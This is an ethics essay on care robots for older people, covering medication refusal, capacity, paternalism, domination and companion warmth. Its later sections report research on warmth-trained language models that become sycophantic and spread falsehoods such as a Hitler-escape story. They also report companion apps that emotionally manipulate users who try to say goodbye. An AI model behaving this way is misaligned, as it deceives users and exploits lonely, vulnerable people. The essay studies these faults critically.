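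A robot that refuses to fetch an extra tablet is declining to take part in harm, but one that refuses to bring Arthur's shoes until he swallows his tablet is using his dependence on it to pressure him. ACCOMPANY, a European Union project that adapted a wheeled robot called Care-O-bot for older people's homes, gave focus groups an example of this kind of pressure. In the example, a robot will not help Nina, a 70-year-old recovering from a stroke, until she says please. Participants generally disliked the attempt to change what she was like, and some worried that she would come to harm while the robot withheld help.

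Even a justified refusal can offend. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) argues that robots need to phrase their refusals carefully as well as decide correctly when to refuse. If the robot tells Arthur, "You had today's tablet at eight, so I can't bring another," he knows the reason and can dispute it if the robot has miscounted.

Physically stopping someone needs the strongest justification. In *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, Li (2022) discusses a robot that stops someone from leaving a building for their safety. If the person cannot judge the danger, leaving that decision to the robot may support the rest of their autonomy, but it also takes away a free choice. Robots can also restrain people without anyone deciding they should. A carer in a Suzhou nursing home told Li about a toileting robot that worked only if residents lay still in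 one position and that rubbed their skin, and the staff went back to doing the job themselves.

### The Andersons' medication robot

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* how they programmed part of this ladder into Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao can find the patient, bring the medicine, talk, and email an overseer, typically a doctor. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

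The overseer gives it five pieces of information:

- when the patient should take the medicine
- the greatest harm that could follow from not taking it
- how long that harm would take to occur
- the greatest good the medicine should do
- how long it would take for that benefit to be lost

The robot uses these inputs to calculate how well it is meeting three duties, and it updates the results as the hours pass: securing the benefit of the medicine, preventing harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. Reminding the patient too often or notifying someone too early violates autonomy, while waiting too long violates the other two duties.

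The Andersons had a learning program derive the rule that settles conflicts between the duties. It used inductive logic to infer a general principle from cases in which humans had already determined the right decision. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Harm therefore counts for more than lost benefit, which has to be severe before it outweighs autonomy. The learning happens while designers are writing the software, so the robot does not learn new ethics from its patients.

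A simplified version shows how the timing works. Suppose that harm builds up steadily:

harm level = H × t ÷ T

H is the greatest possible harm, t is the number of hours since the dose was due, and T is the number of hours the full harm takes to arrive. The scale and thresholds are illustrative. Arthur's doctor enters an H of 2 and a T of 96 hours. If the robot is set to remind him again at a level of 0.25 and email the doctor at a level of 1, it reminds him after 12 hours, because 2 × 12 ÷ 96 = 0.25, and sends the email after 48 hours. A more cautious doctor who entered 24 hours for T would bring the second reminder forward to 3 hours and the email to 12. For a vitamin pill with an H of 0, harm alone would never trigger an email.

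This kind of system is easy to inspect because the robot can report which duty took priority and the doctor can see which number to change. The Andersons think a robot must be able to justify its behaviour by referring to its principle.

The rule's weakness is its inputs, which all come from the overseer and leave out how likely the harm is, whether it is reversible, what Arthur has said he wants, and why he is refusing. In the example, the second reminder arrives at eight in the evening, when a water tablet would keep him up half the night. The obvious solution is to take it after the match, but the rule gives the robot no reason to ask about his day.

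A later version of the system has seven duties, including preventing immobility and keeping the robot ready for use, and six actions, with warning the patient now separate from notifying someone. These changes help the system distinguish more situations, but they do not show that the duties are weighted correctly, and a suitably designed utilitarian calculation gives the same answer in the medication case. The article describes a demonstration and reports no results from patients.

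The Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, and they think machines should not decide alone where ethicists disagree about what is permissible. That second limit is sensible but may exclude many of the decisions a medication robot would face. Ethicists readily agree about a patient who forgets an antibiotic, but they are less likely to agree about a man who would rather have a free morning than a slightly lower risk of heart trouble.

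### Competent refusal and advanced dementia

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision when it needs to be made. Someone may have the capacity to refuse medication but not to manage the sale of a house. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, people lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, or communicate a choice. The Act presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision does not by itself show that they lack it.

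On Thursday Arthur clearly has capacity. He knows what the tablet does and is accepting a small risk to have a comfortable morning. The robot should ask whether he wants a reminder when he gets home, and accept his answer without requiring a reason.

Suppose he enjoys his freedom and skips his Friday and Saturday doses as well. By Saturday his bathroom scales show two extra kilograms, which gives the robot a good new reason to try to persuade him. It can tell him the figure, explain that it may mean fluid is building up, and offer to ring the nurse. If he understands and still refuses, the robot should accept his decision, unless he agreed beforehand that someone would be told about three missed doses.

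If he is breathless and confused on Sunday, the robot should call for help, even though he refused his tablets earlier. Acute illness can take away a person's capacity to make decisions within hours, and refusing a tablet does not mean refusing help in an emergency.

Suppose Arthur is now 87 and has advanced dementia. He doesn't know that he has heart failure, thinks the tablet is poison, and shuts his mouth. Informing him achieves little because he cannot use the information, and repeated reminders only frighten him. Since these steps no longer work, the robot should tell a human carer early, but his lack of capacity doesn't entitle it to push him harder itself.

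Unlike the robot, the carer can come back in half an hour, try a liquid version, or ask the doctor whether the medicine still does enough good to be worth a daily fight. Hiding it in his jam would be a serious step even for her. In English care practice, a formal decision involving the people responsible for his treatment is expected before anyone gives medicine covertly. A robot that serves a man his breakfast should never be able to hide medicine in it on its own initiative.

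His closed mouth still matters, even though it is not an informed decision. It shows that he is frightened or doesn't want what is happening now, and anyone acting in his interests has to count that distress as a harm.

Mild cognitive impairment lies between these two versions of Arthur. It is a decline beyond what is normal for someone's age, and it affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over. Respess, Blalock and Lobaton give that figure in *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* and say it is vital for a robot to know when to dispense medicine that the patient has not asked for. Setting out a dose that someone forgot to request can be kind, but it is harder to decide what the robot should do if the person refuses it.

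The robot should not judge capacity itself. A system designed to get people to take their tablets could easily treat refusal as evidence of confusion, and so count people as competent only while they agreed with it. The off-switch calculation had the same flaw. The robot can report what it has observed, such as Arthur asking the date four times this morning, and a person who knows him can find out why.

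Instructions given in advance help when a person's capacity fluctuates. While he is well, Arthur could tell the robot to ring his neighbour Sheila if he misses his tablets for three days, and not to involve his son. This gives the robot his permission, which a doctor's estimate of harm could not. He can cancel the instruction as long as he is competent, even in the middle of an argument about tablets. Once he has dementia, the instruction may conflict with what he now seems to want, and a human has to decide what it was meant to cover.

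### Wording and frequency

The way a robot makes a request can lead people to resist it. People who feel that someone is taking a choice away from them may get angry, ignore the advice, or do the opposite. This resistance to perceived pressure is called psychological reactance.

Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010), in *The Dominant Robot*, found that threatening robots caused reactance, especially when the robot's goals differed from the user's, as they do when a user refuses medication. The same researchers then ran an online experiment in which participants read advice on saving energy with a washing machine, presented as text alone, with a still picture of a robot, or with a short film clip of the robot. Both the picture and the clip produced more reactance than text alone. The experiment also confirmed earlier findings on controlling language, which tells people what they must do.

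In a laboratory study, *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018), Ghazali and colleagues compared three persuaders: an artificial agent without a robot body, a robot with a human-like face that spoke and blinked, and a robot that also moved its head, changed its expression and put feeling into its voice. People showed more reactance to persuaders with more social cues, particularly when they felt involved in the task. *Poker Face Influence* likewise reports less reactance to a robot with minimal social cues.

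These results are awkward for companies that give their robots expressive faces to make them likeable. They don't settle how a medication robot should look, because people may respond differently to advice about their heart than to advice about a washing machine. Having a body may also make a robot more likely to be obeyed. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites healthcare research in which people followed instructions from a physical robot more than from a tablet computer. A robot could plausibly get people to take more of their pills and also make them more resentful, so a trial that counted only pills would miss the resentment.

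Repeating a forceful reminder may make people resist it more. PsyPost's *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, which reports on research into health messages, describes the link between reactance and weaker persuasion as modest but able to build up over time. A care robot can repeat the same message every day, which makes it harder to avoid than a leaflet.

Moral appeals don't look promising either. In three experiments with 1,693 participants in total, a robot's moral advice did not deter cheating, and reactance was associated with how much moral capacity people saw in the robot. Telling Arthur that he owes it to his son to look after himself might not work either.

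The studies support the first of the following rules fairly directly. The others combine older people's objections with ethical judgement.

- State the fact and leave the choice open. "Your water tablet is due. Would you like it now, later or not today?" is better than "You must take your tablet now."
- Ask about the obstacle once, and act on the answer. If the match is the problem, offer a later time.
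- Give only reasons that are true and concern his health. A sad face when he refuses is emotional manipulation. Designers can put it on a list of forbidden actions, so that no predicted health benefit leads the software to select it.
- Speak to him as an adult. In Respess and colleagues' pilot, in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners interacted with a humanoid robot, worries about patronising language were widespread.
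- Accept a refusal in plain words, and say what happens next: "All right. I'll mention it tomorrow at eight."

ACCOMPANY's ethicists also warn about the friendly-sounding phrase "let's do it together". Offering Arthur company on a walk would address his fear if he were afraid of falling, but if he dislikes walking in the rain, the offer treats his reason for not going as mere reluctance, as adults often do with children. A machine can also be too polite, and one that apologises before every reminder soon becomes tiresome.

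None of these experiments establishes how often a robot may speak unprompted, but it needs a limit. A robot that repeats a reminder every ten minutes for two hours, for each of four daily medicines, can interrupt someone 48 times a day. Comments about water, exercise or the weather would add to that total.

A cautious starting point is one prompt when the dose is due and one more at a time the person picks. After a clear refusal, the robot stays quiet about that dose unless it learns something new, such as the weight gain on Saturday. The limit should cover all the robot's functions together. Otherwise, the people who design its medication, hydration and exercise programs will each add a reasonable number of prompts, and the person will get too many in total. Fires and medical emergencies are exceptions.

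People should be able to change these limits themselves. Andriella and colleagues list the frequency of notifications among the things users can set, and note that such settings disadvantage people without the time, confidence or technical skill to adjust them. Many people also leave defaults unchanged, so the default has to be few notifications. Letting the robot learn the frequency from experience is risky too, because if Arthur usually gives in at the fifth request, a program that repeats whatever succeeds will learn to ask five times.

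### The dispute over paternalism

ACCOMPANY's ethicists gave the clearest case for putting autonomy first. They listed six values for a home robot: autonomy, independence, enablement (help to keep or regain abilities), safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, they argued, autonomy should normally prevail. Younger adults are free to take risks, keep bad company and ignore their doctors, and in the ethicists' view neither old age nor needing help with the shopping removes that freedom by itself. If someone would rather be bruised for a week than stay in a chair, the robot should let her get up, and she should be able to turn off its advice about walking frames.

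They allowed exceptions to this priority. The robot should refuse a suicidal request, and it may sometimes report a fall against the person's wishes. But they set the threshold for major harm high, because a low one would let safety override everything else. They also wrote about people with nearly full cognitive abilities, so their framework gives little guidance for Arthur at 87.

The project then held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and Britain, in which 123 people discussed four scenarios, including Nina's. The participants were older people, relatives or friends who cared for them, and paid carers. They mostly agreed that autonomy came first, and one older participant said of older people that "if they say no it should be no". When disagreements arose, the older people looked for compromises, the relatives relied on persuasion, and the paid carers talked of negotiation and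 conceded less.

Some of the persuasion that participants proposed was dishonest. In one scenario, a daughter wants her father, Frank, to join an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old for new friends. One participant suggested opening the forum and pretending to have pressed the wrong button. Families do such things, and Frank might have enjoyed it, but a designer who built the trick into a robot would make it standard in thousands of homes.

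Participants were warier of pressure from a machine than from a person. Some liked that a robot never tires of encouraging someone, but others saw that it could wear the person down. Participants also worried about Marie, who has leg ulcers and should walk to the kitchen for her drinks. If the robot refused to fetch them, she might go thirsty before she gave in. The researchers concluded that a persuasive robot may be better than a persistent one.

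Falls were the main exception. Louis, who is 75, doesn't want his robot to tell his daughters-in-law every time he falls, because he can usually get up. Then one day he lies on the floor for hours and develops an infection. In every group the predominant feeling was that the robot should summon help whatever Louis wanted. Participants were willing to let him choose whom it called, and to give him time to get up first. One paid carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. (Jenkins and Draper analysed the same groups' views on monitoring.)

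The groups discussed imagined robots, in scenarios the researchers wrote to bring out conflicts between the six values. Even so, the result about Louis is evidence against a simple rule of putting autonomy first. Participants valued both autonomy and safety, and they wanted the robot to act when the danger was serious.

People who favor protecting health can build on that. Many doses are missed because people forget, so a firm reminder helps them do what they already intended. Ill health also takes away autonomy, since Arthur can't play bowls while he is in hospital. And it burdens other people, as when Louis's daughters-in-law took turns staying with him during the day after his infection.

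The point about memory is sound, but it supports reminders that people have accepted and has little bearing on someone who remembers and refuses. The point about future autonomy would justify far too much, such as letting a robot take away unhealthy food. The burden on relatives is the most serious of the three, and it gives them a right to decide what help they can offer. A daughter-in-law may honestly tell Louis that she can't keep helping him unless the robot calls someone when he is stuck on the floor. That puts pressure on him too, but he can argue with her, and he knows what she is asking for.

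Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, object to how such debates begin. Ableism is prejudice and discrimination against disabled people, including the assumption that they need rescuing because they are disabled. A robot can embody that assumption before it speaks. In their example, María has had a stroke and lives alone. She refuses both a nurse and assisted living, so her son Matthew offers her a robot that will send him alerts. If he imposes the robot on her, its presence is paternalistic however politely it behaves, and so is each alert she has not agreed to.

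Ghosh and colleagues describe robot-mediated paternalism, in which a robot takes part in something meant to benefit the user, and the user either doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it. A robot that quietly steers Arthur towards low-salt recipes is an example. They call it "robot-mediated" because a robot has no intentions of its own, and the responsibility lies with the people who designed and installed it. They look for the causes at three levels: unequal power among the people involved, the design process, and the interaction itself. Better wording deals only with the interaction. If María's doctor, her son and the manufacturer decide what counts as a benefit to her, a courteous robot will still carry out their decision.

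This usefully corrects the ladder, which starts after the robot is in the room and somebody has chosen its goal. For Arthur, the first question would be whether he wanted a machine involved with his tablets at all. Negotiating goals with the owner, as ElliQ does, comes closer to addressing that question but still depends on the owner having wanted the robot.

The critique is less helpful about what to do when agreement fails. Ghosh and colleagues accept that carers of people with dementia sometimes have to override a decision for safety, and they ask whether Matthew should leave his mother alone if she may have another stroke. They don't answer, and instead plan a checklist of questions for designers because they doubt that one rule could fit every case. Li's relational account of autonomy offers part of an answer because it includes the relationships that support or undermine a person's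 choices. María, for example, may be freer if her son rings every evening than if he installs a robot and stops ringing.

### Interference and domination

Suppose Arthur's robot asks once, accepts his refusals and never tells his son anything without permission. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives a reason why this might still not be enough. Pettit distinguishes interference from domination. Someone interferes with you by blocking one of your choices or making it worse, and dominates you by having the power to do so as they please, whether or not they use it. The classic illustration is a slave with a kindly master. Even if the master never gives a harsh order, the slave still depends on his permission and has every reason to keep him in a good mood.

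On this account, Arthur is dominated if his son can turn on hourly reminders from a phone without asking him, or if the manufacturer can do so through a software update. This is true even if the son is devoted and the company is well run, because either could overrule Arthur and nobody could check them.

Interference can also occur without domination. Arthur might ask the robot to keep his sleeping tablets out of reach after eleven at night. If it refuses to fetch them at midnight, it interferes with what he wants then. But he made the arrangement and can cancel it in the morning.

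The usual tests miss this distinction. An observer who spent a week in Arthur's flat could see the robot accept each of his refusals and rate it non-domineering, because a count of refusals would not reveal the son's access to the settings.

Many people apparently think that ownership confers this sort of authority. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose robot might belong to her, to her doctor or hospital, or to a worried relative. Respondents' answers depended on who owned it. Pettit's account suggests the opposite conclusion. Paying for a machine gives nobody the right to run another adult's life in her own home. (Parents have an authority over young children that Arthur's son does not have over his father.)

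Good intentions cannot remove the power, so the design has to:

1. Leave out capabilities that nobody should have. If the robot has no connection to the door lock, no update can use it to lock Arthur in.
2. Make changes to reminders, messages and refusals wait for Arthur's own confirmation. The old setting stays until he gives it.
3. Separate security fixes from updates that alter how the robot influences him, and let him decline the second kind without losing the robot's other functions.
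4. Keep a record, in language he can follow, of who changed a setting and whom the robot has told about him.
5. Give him someone outside the family and the company who can hear a complaint and reverse a change.
6. Let him send the robot away without losing his human care.

Nobody could responsibly remove the power to override Arthur at 87, so the aim is to make whoever holds it accountable. A particular person, not the manufacturer, holds the power for a stated purpose. That person has to try the least restrictive option first and loses the power on a fixed date unless an independent reviewer renews it.

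Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, philosophers who have argued against Pettit, tie freedom to how probable interference is. On their view, Arthur loses very little if his son will almost certainly never change the settings. That is a fair point about a devoted son. But Arthur may not know how his son would react, and he may take the tablet mainly to keep the reminders from starting. The probability of interference is also much harder to judge for a company, which may have new owners in five years.

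The critic can rightly add that nobody can abolish such power completely, so domination is a matter of degree. Arthur's son has a key to the flat and could unplug the robot or pressure his father in other ways. But a robot that acts at the son's discretion all day gives him a power he did not have when he had to drive over and argue.

The critic's case is strongest in emergencies. A robot that waits for permission may leave Arthur on the floor. A rule that he agreed to in advance, such as calling Sheila after ten minutes, gets him help without giving anyone discretion over him. But he may one day have a stroke while sitting upright in his chair, which wouldn't trigger the rule but which a son with full access would have noticed. Before Arthur decides how much access to give his son, he is entitled to hear that limiting it may lead to his death.

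Consent controls can also fail under ordinary family pressure. If Arthur's son stands beside him, says it's only a setting and asks him to press yes, the robot will record the consent as valid. Someone would have to ask Arthur again after his son has gone home.

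## Being warm without misleading people or making them dependent

Even a robot that accepts every refusal can have power over someone who has grown fond of it. Warmth means signs of friendliness, empathy and good intent in a system's words or behaviour. It is most of what a companion robot offers, and few people would want a machine without it to wake or wash them. But warmth can lead people to prefer a false answer to a true one, and it can make a conversation hard to end.

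### What warmth does for a lonely or anxious person

Researchers at the University of British Columbia invited older adults with dementia and their family care partners to hold LOVOT, a soft robot that is warm to the touch, follows people with its eyes and coos. Abbasian and Ashar, in *Heartstrings and Hardware*, report that participants described joy and curiosity as well as hesitation.

Much of the comfort of a talking companion seems to come from feeling heard. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which AI companions eased loneliness for this reason. Someone lying awake at three in the morning worrying about a hospital appointment can talk to a robot when nobody else is up.

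It is less clear whether the relief lasts. 404 Media describes an experiment with new college students in which texting a random stranger significantly affected loneliness and talking to a chatbot did not. The same laboratory followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use were lonelier, though this may be because lonely people turn to chatbots more. Students are also surrounded by possible friends, unlike a housebound woman of 85. Still, the experiment is a reason to try a regular call from a volunteer before buying her a robot.

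### The cost in accuracy

People often soften the truth to be kind, and language models learn from what people write. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether making a model friendlier makes it less accurate, using five models of different sizes (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o).

The training data came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 of its replies. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply with more empathy, informality and validation, and told it to keep the facts unchanged. They then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies, a method called supervised fine-tuning. A warmth score, which human ratings supported, rose sharply over the first two passes through the data. The researchers compared each original model with its version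 after those two passes.

Both versions answered questions with checkable answers: 500 on trivia, 500 on common falsehoods, 500 on medicine and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. In some runs, the researchers added a sentence where the user expressed a feeling such as sadness or stated a wrong answer as their own belief. GPT-4o marked the replies, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

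| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, an emotion and a false belief | 12.1 |

Ibrahim and colleagues summarise the rise in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increases in the table are near or below the bottom of that range, so the biggest increases must come from particular models and kinds of question. Even the smallest average increase is a lot, given that the original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by about 60% in relative terms.

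The warm models were also about 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and claimed that declassified American documents supported the idea that he escaped.

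Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' replies were somewhat shorter, but their error rates were still 7 points higher than the originals' after adjusting for length.

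This is good evidence that something about the warm style caused the errors, though not necessarily the warmth itself, because the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in other ways. The researchers also compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so some rewrites could have softened a correction and taught the models to do the same. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects, although one model's accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

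The study provides little direct evidence about robots. It tested models on isolated questions, without robots, voices or older people, whereas a companion talks with the same person for months. A robot can also be warm without words. PARO does this through its fur and slow movements, so its warmth carries no risk of bad medical advice. A designer might therefore convey warmth through a robot's voice, pace and touch and keep its factual answers plain, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this.

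The result on sadness should still worry anyone who builds a talking companion for bereaved or ill people, since they will often be sad when they ask it something. The usual tests would miss the problem, so a team that changes a robot's personality should repeat its accuracy tests afterwards, with the questions worded as an unhappy person might ask them.

### Heavy use and dependence

Dependence here means relying on a system in a way that displaces a person's abilities or relationships, not just using it often. A man who chats with his robot for an hour a day and still goes to choir practice is not dependent on it in this sense, but he may be if he drops choir practice to stay in with the robot.

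The largest trial here involved chatbots rather than robots. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed four weeks of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or topics of their choice. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

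In the revised analysis for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the assigned voice or topic had no significant effect on loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. A companion report by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, had described better outcomes with voice after adjusting for time spent. The revised analysis gives designers no reason to rely on voice to improve these outcomes.

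People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had, but this is only a correlation. Heavy use may crowd out other people, but someone whose friends have moved away may also talk to a chatbot more and feel worse without the chatbot being the cause. Participants overall ended the month less lonely and also less sociable. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, and the 61% who did not complete it may have differed from those who did.

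Phang and colleagues also used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most conversations showed few cues. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.

An average can therefore hide the people in trouble. A company could report high average satisfaction across 1,000 households even if 20 owners had stopped seeing their friends. Such problems may well be more common among owners of a robot sold to isolated people than among ChatGPT users, because loneliness is the reason those owners bought it.

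Companies' decisions can also hurt people who have become attached to their products. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported something like grief when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. Before selling a robot with a personality, a firm should decide how it will change that personality or withdraw the robot, and how much notice it will give owners.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

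Some companion apps appear to encourage heavy use. De Freitas and colleagues tested how six of them respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then sent a farewell. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the farewell was emotionally manipulative.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six AI companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. In some replies, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it implied that leaving would hurt it or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies. The researchers scripted the goodbyes, although they call them "real farewells". The percentages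 describe the apps' behaviour after a very short chat, so they don't show how often an established user would get such a reply.

The researchers then measured the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received one of six replies. They could then leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
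|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, accounted for much of the extra conversation. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied again. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, often politely. One person whom the chatbot had tried to restrain offered to come back after eight that evening.

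The hint was the most effective tactic. In another experiment, people who read it were no more likely to say they would stop using the app or warn others about it than people who read a neutral reply. The pleading and grabbing did put people off, so a company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would learn to drop those tactics and keep the hint.

The extra time was under two minutes even with the hint, and nobody measured dependence. But the participants were adults, with an average age of 42, who could leave the chat by closing a window. An older woman in bed with a robot beside her has fewer ways to end a conversation, and politeness might keep her talking much longer. When the user ends a conversation, a companion robot needs to end it too, in one sentence at most and without asking a question.

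### ElliQ's code of ethics

Intuition Robotics has published a code of ethics for ElliQ that deals with most of these problems. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Hastings Center for Bioethics, reproduces the code in full and analyses it alongside related company documents. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, and Gili Ilan, an employee, are co-authors of the paper and helped to write the documents it analyses. The paper is a close reading of what the company intends and does not measure effects on users.

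Five of the company's commitments bear on warmth and dependence.

- ElliQ never poses as a human. It reminds users that it is a robot, especially if it detects confusion.
- The user has to accept wellness goals. If a daughter suggests more walking, ElliQ puts the idea to her mother and promotes it only if she agrees.
- ElliQ limits how often it starts a conversation each day.
- It encourages contact with other people, for example by suggesting a call to a friend.
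- The company does not use the relationship to sell further products or services.

The limit on overtures is unusual because many companies judge their apps by how much time people spend on them, and the limit works against that. The rule about goals also protects users from relatives who would like to manage them through the robot. There is an exception if a user connects ElliQ to her doctors, who then set some goals, such as medication instructions. Her agreement to the connection may not mean that she agreed to every later instruction.

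Other parts of the code are looser. It describes ElliQ's power to "drive human behavior change" and says the user's wishes should govern this "when possible", but doesn't define when it isn't. The published text gives no figure for the daily limit. The company also claims that the companionship is free from commercial interests. This is hard to accept because, although refusing to upsell removes one temptation, the company's income still depends on people wanting to keep the robot.

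Berlinger and colleagues refer to ElliQ as "she" because of the robot's voice and persona. They say that the code limits human-like behaviour without rejecting it, which seems a reasonable aim. But users can know that ElliQ is a robot and still think that it misses them when they are out, so telling them it is a robot doesn't correct a mistaken belief about its feelings.

Most of the commitments would be easy to check. An outsider could count how often ElliQ starts an interaction on an ordinary day, turn down a goal and see whether ElliQ raises it again, and ask users' friends whether they hear from the user more or less often than before. Until someone independent runs these checks, the code is best treated as a good specification of how ElliQ should behave.

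### China's rules on human-like services

A company can change its own code of conduct at any time, but China has made some similar commitments compulsory through rules on human-like AI interaction services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment in December 2025, and the rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social contact or make users dependent. When users showed signs of relying on the AI too much, providers had to remind them that they were talking to an AI. Providers also had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Companionship services had to offer an easy way to exit and stop when the user asked to leave, which would rule out the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found.

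The draft required providers to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and required providers to notify that contact if the user's life, health or property was in danger. It also prohibited services that imitate an older user's relatives. Providers have to follow the final text, which may differ from the draft in some details.

A two-hour reminder does little for someone who talks to a robot for ten minutes, twenty times a day. Detecting dependence requires the provider to monitor people's emotions, which creates a privacy problem. The ban on imitating relatives is the most contestable provision. A widow might find comfort in hearing her husband's voice, and if she is competent, she could reasonably say that this is her own business. The case for a ban is much stronger if she has dementia and would think he was alive.

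### The argument that companion robots deceive

The philosopher Robert Sparrow criticised robot pets on these grounds in 2002, and he and Linda Sparrow extended the criticism to aged care in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. A companion robot gives its main benefit only to someone who believes, at some level, that it cares about them or enjoys their company.
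2. That belief is false.
3. People want to have friends and be loved, and only believing that they are loved is a poor substitute.
4. A maker who designs a robot to encourage the belief therefore wrongs the person, even if the person is happy.

Robert Sparrow adds that people have a weak duty to see the world as it is, and that sentimentality about a machine violates it.

One reply is that an adult can enjoy stroking a robot seal without mistaking it for a real animal, just as people cry at films without believing that anyone has died. That would fit Moyle and colleagues' trial, in which residents did not clearly get more pleasure from PARO than from a switched-off version, although the trial can't show what the residents believed.

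Russell Blackford, in *Robots and Reality* (2012), accepts that some owners will half-believe in their robot pets but doubts that this matters much, since people indulge in small sentimental illusions every day and remain honest in general. John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), argues that a robot that shows an emotion it lacks isn't really deceiving anyone, and that the serious wrong is when a robot hides something it can do. An example would be a robot seal that secretly recorded conversations while it purred.

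Amanda and Noel Sharkey have argued that people can be deceived without anyone intending it. This seems right, and it answers defenders who sometimes say that no one intends to deceive, since the maker labels the product as a robot. A designer who knows that some users will take a robot's affection as real, and who makes it more affectionate to keep them using it, is still responsible for the deception despite the label.

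The first step in the Sparrows' argument is a psychological claim that is probably false for many owners of robot pets. Their argument works better against a talking companion that says "I missed you". People can interpret a purr as they like, but "I missed you" is untrue, and it uses words people normally use to tell each other how they feel. The same objection applies to AI toys that tell children they love them. A designer can drop such sentences and still have the robot say "It's good that you're back. Your sister rang at three."

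### A person who believes the robot is alive

Edith, an invented case, is 88, has advanced dementia and lives in a care home. She has a robot cat that purrs when she strokes it, and she believes it is alive. She is calmer with it on her lap and talks about the cats she used to own.

The comparison with films doesn't help here, because Edith isn't pretending. Blackford's tolerance for small illusions is also easier to accept for people who could see through them if they tried. So the Sparrows' first two steps fit Edith better than they fit most people. But she can hardly have a duty to see the world accurately when her illness prevents it, and she would gain little from the truth if she soon forgot it. Staff might also upset her each time they told her that her cat was a machine.

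ElliQ reminds confused users that it is a robot, and those reminders could have the same effect on Edith. Berlinger and colleagues point out that Intuition Robotics designed ElliQ for people living alone, whereas robot pets were meant for people with dementia.

What Edith would have thought of this before her illness also matters. If she hated being fooled, her family may reasonably feel that the cat makes her ridiculous. If she always said she would be content with a cat on her lap, that counts in its favour.

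Edith's belief can also harm her. She may save her dinner for the cat, refuse to go to bed because it hasn't been out, or think it has died when the battery runs down. Abbasian and Ashar ask who is accountable for the emotional effects of such a robot, and suggest it could be the developer, the home or the staff. In Edith's case, the home should name one person who watches for these signs and can take the cat away.

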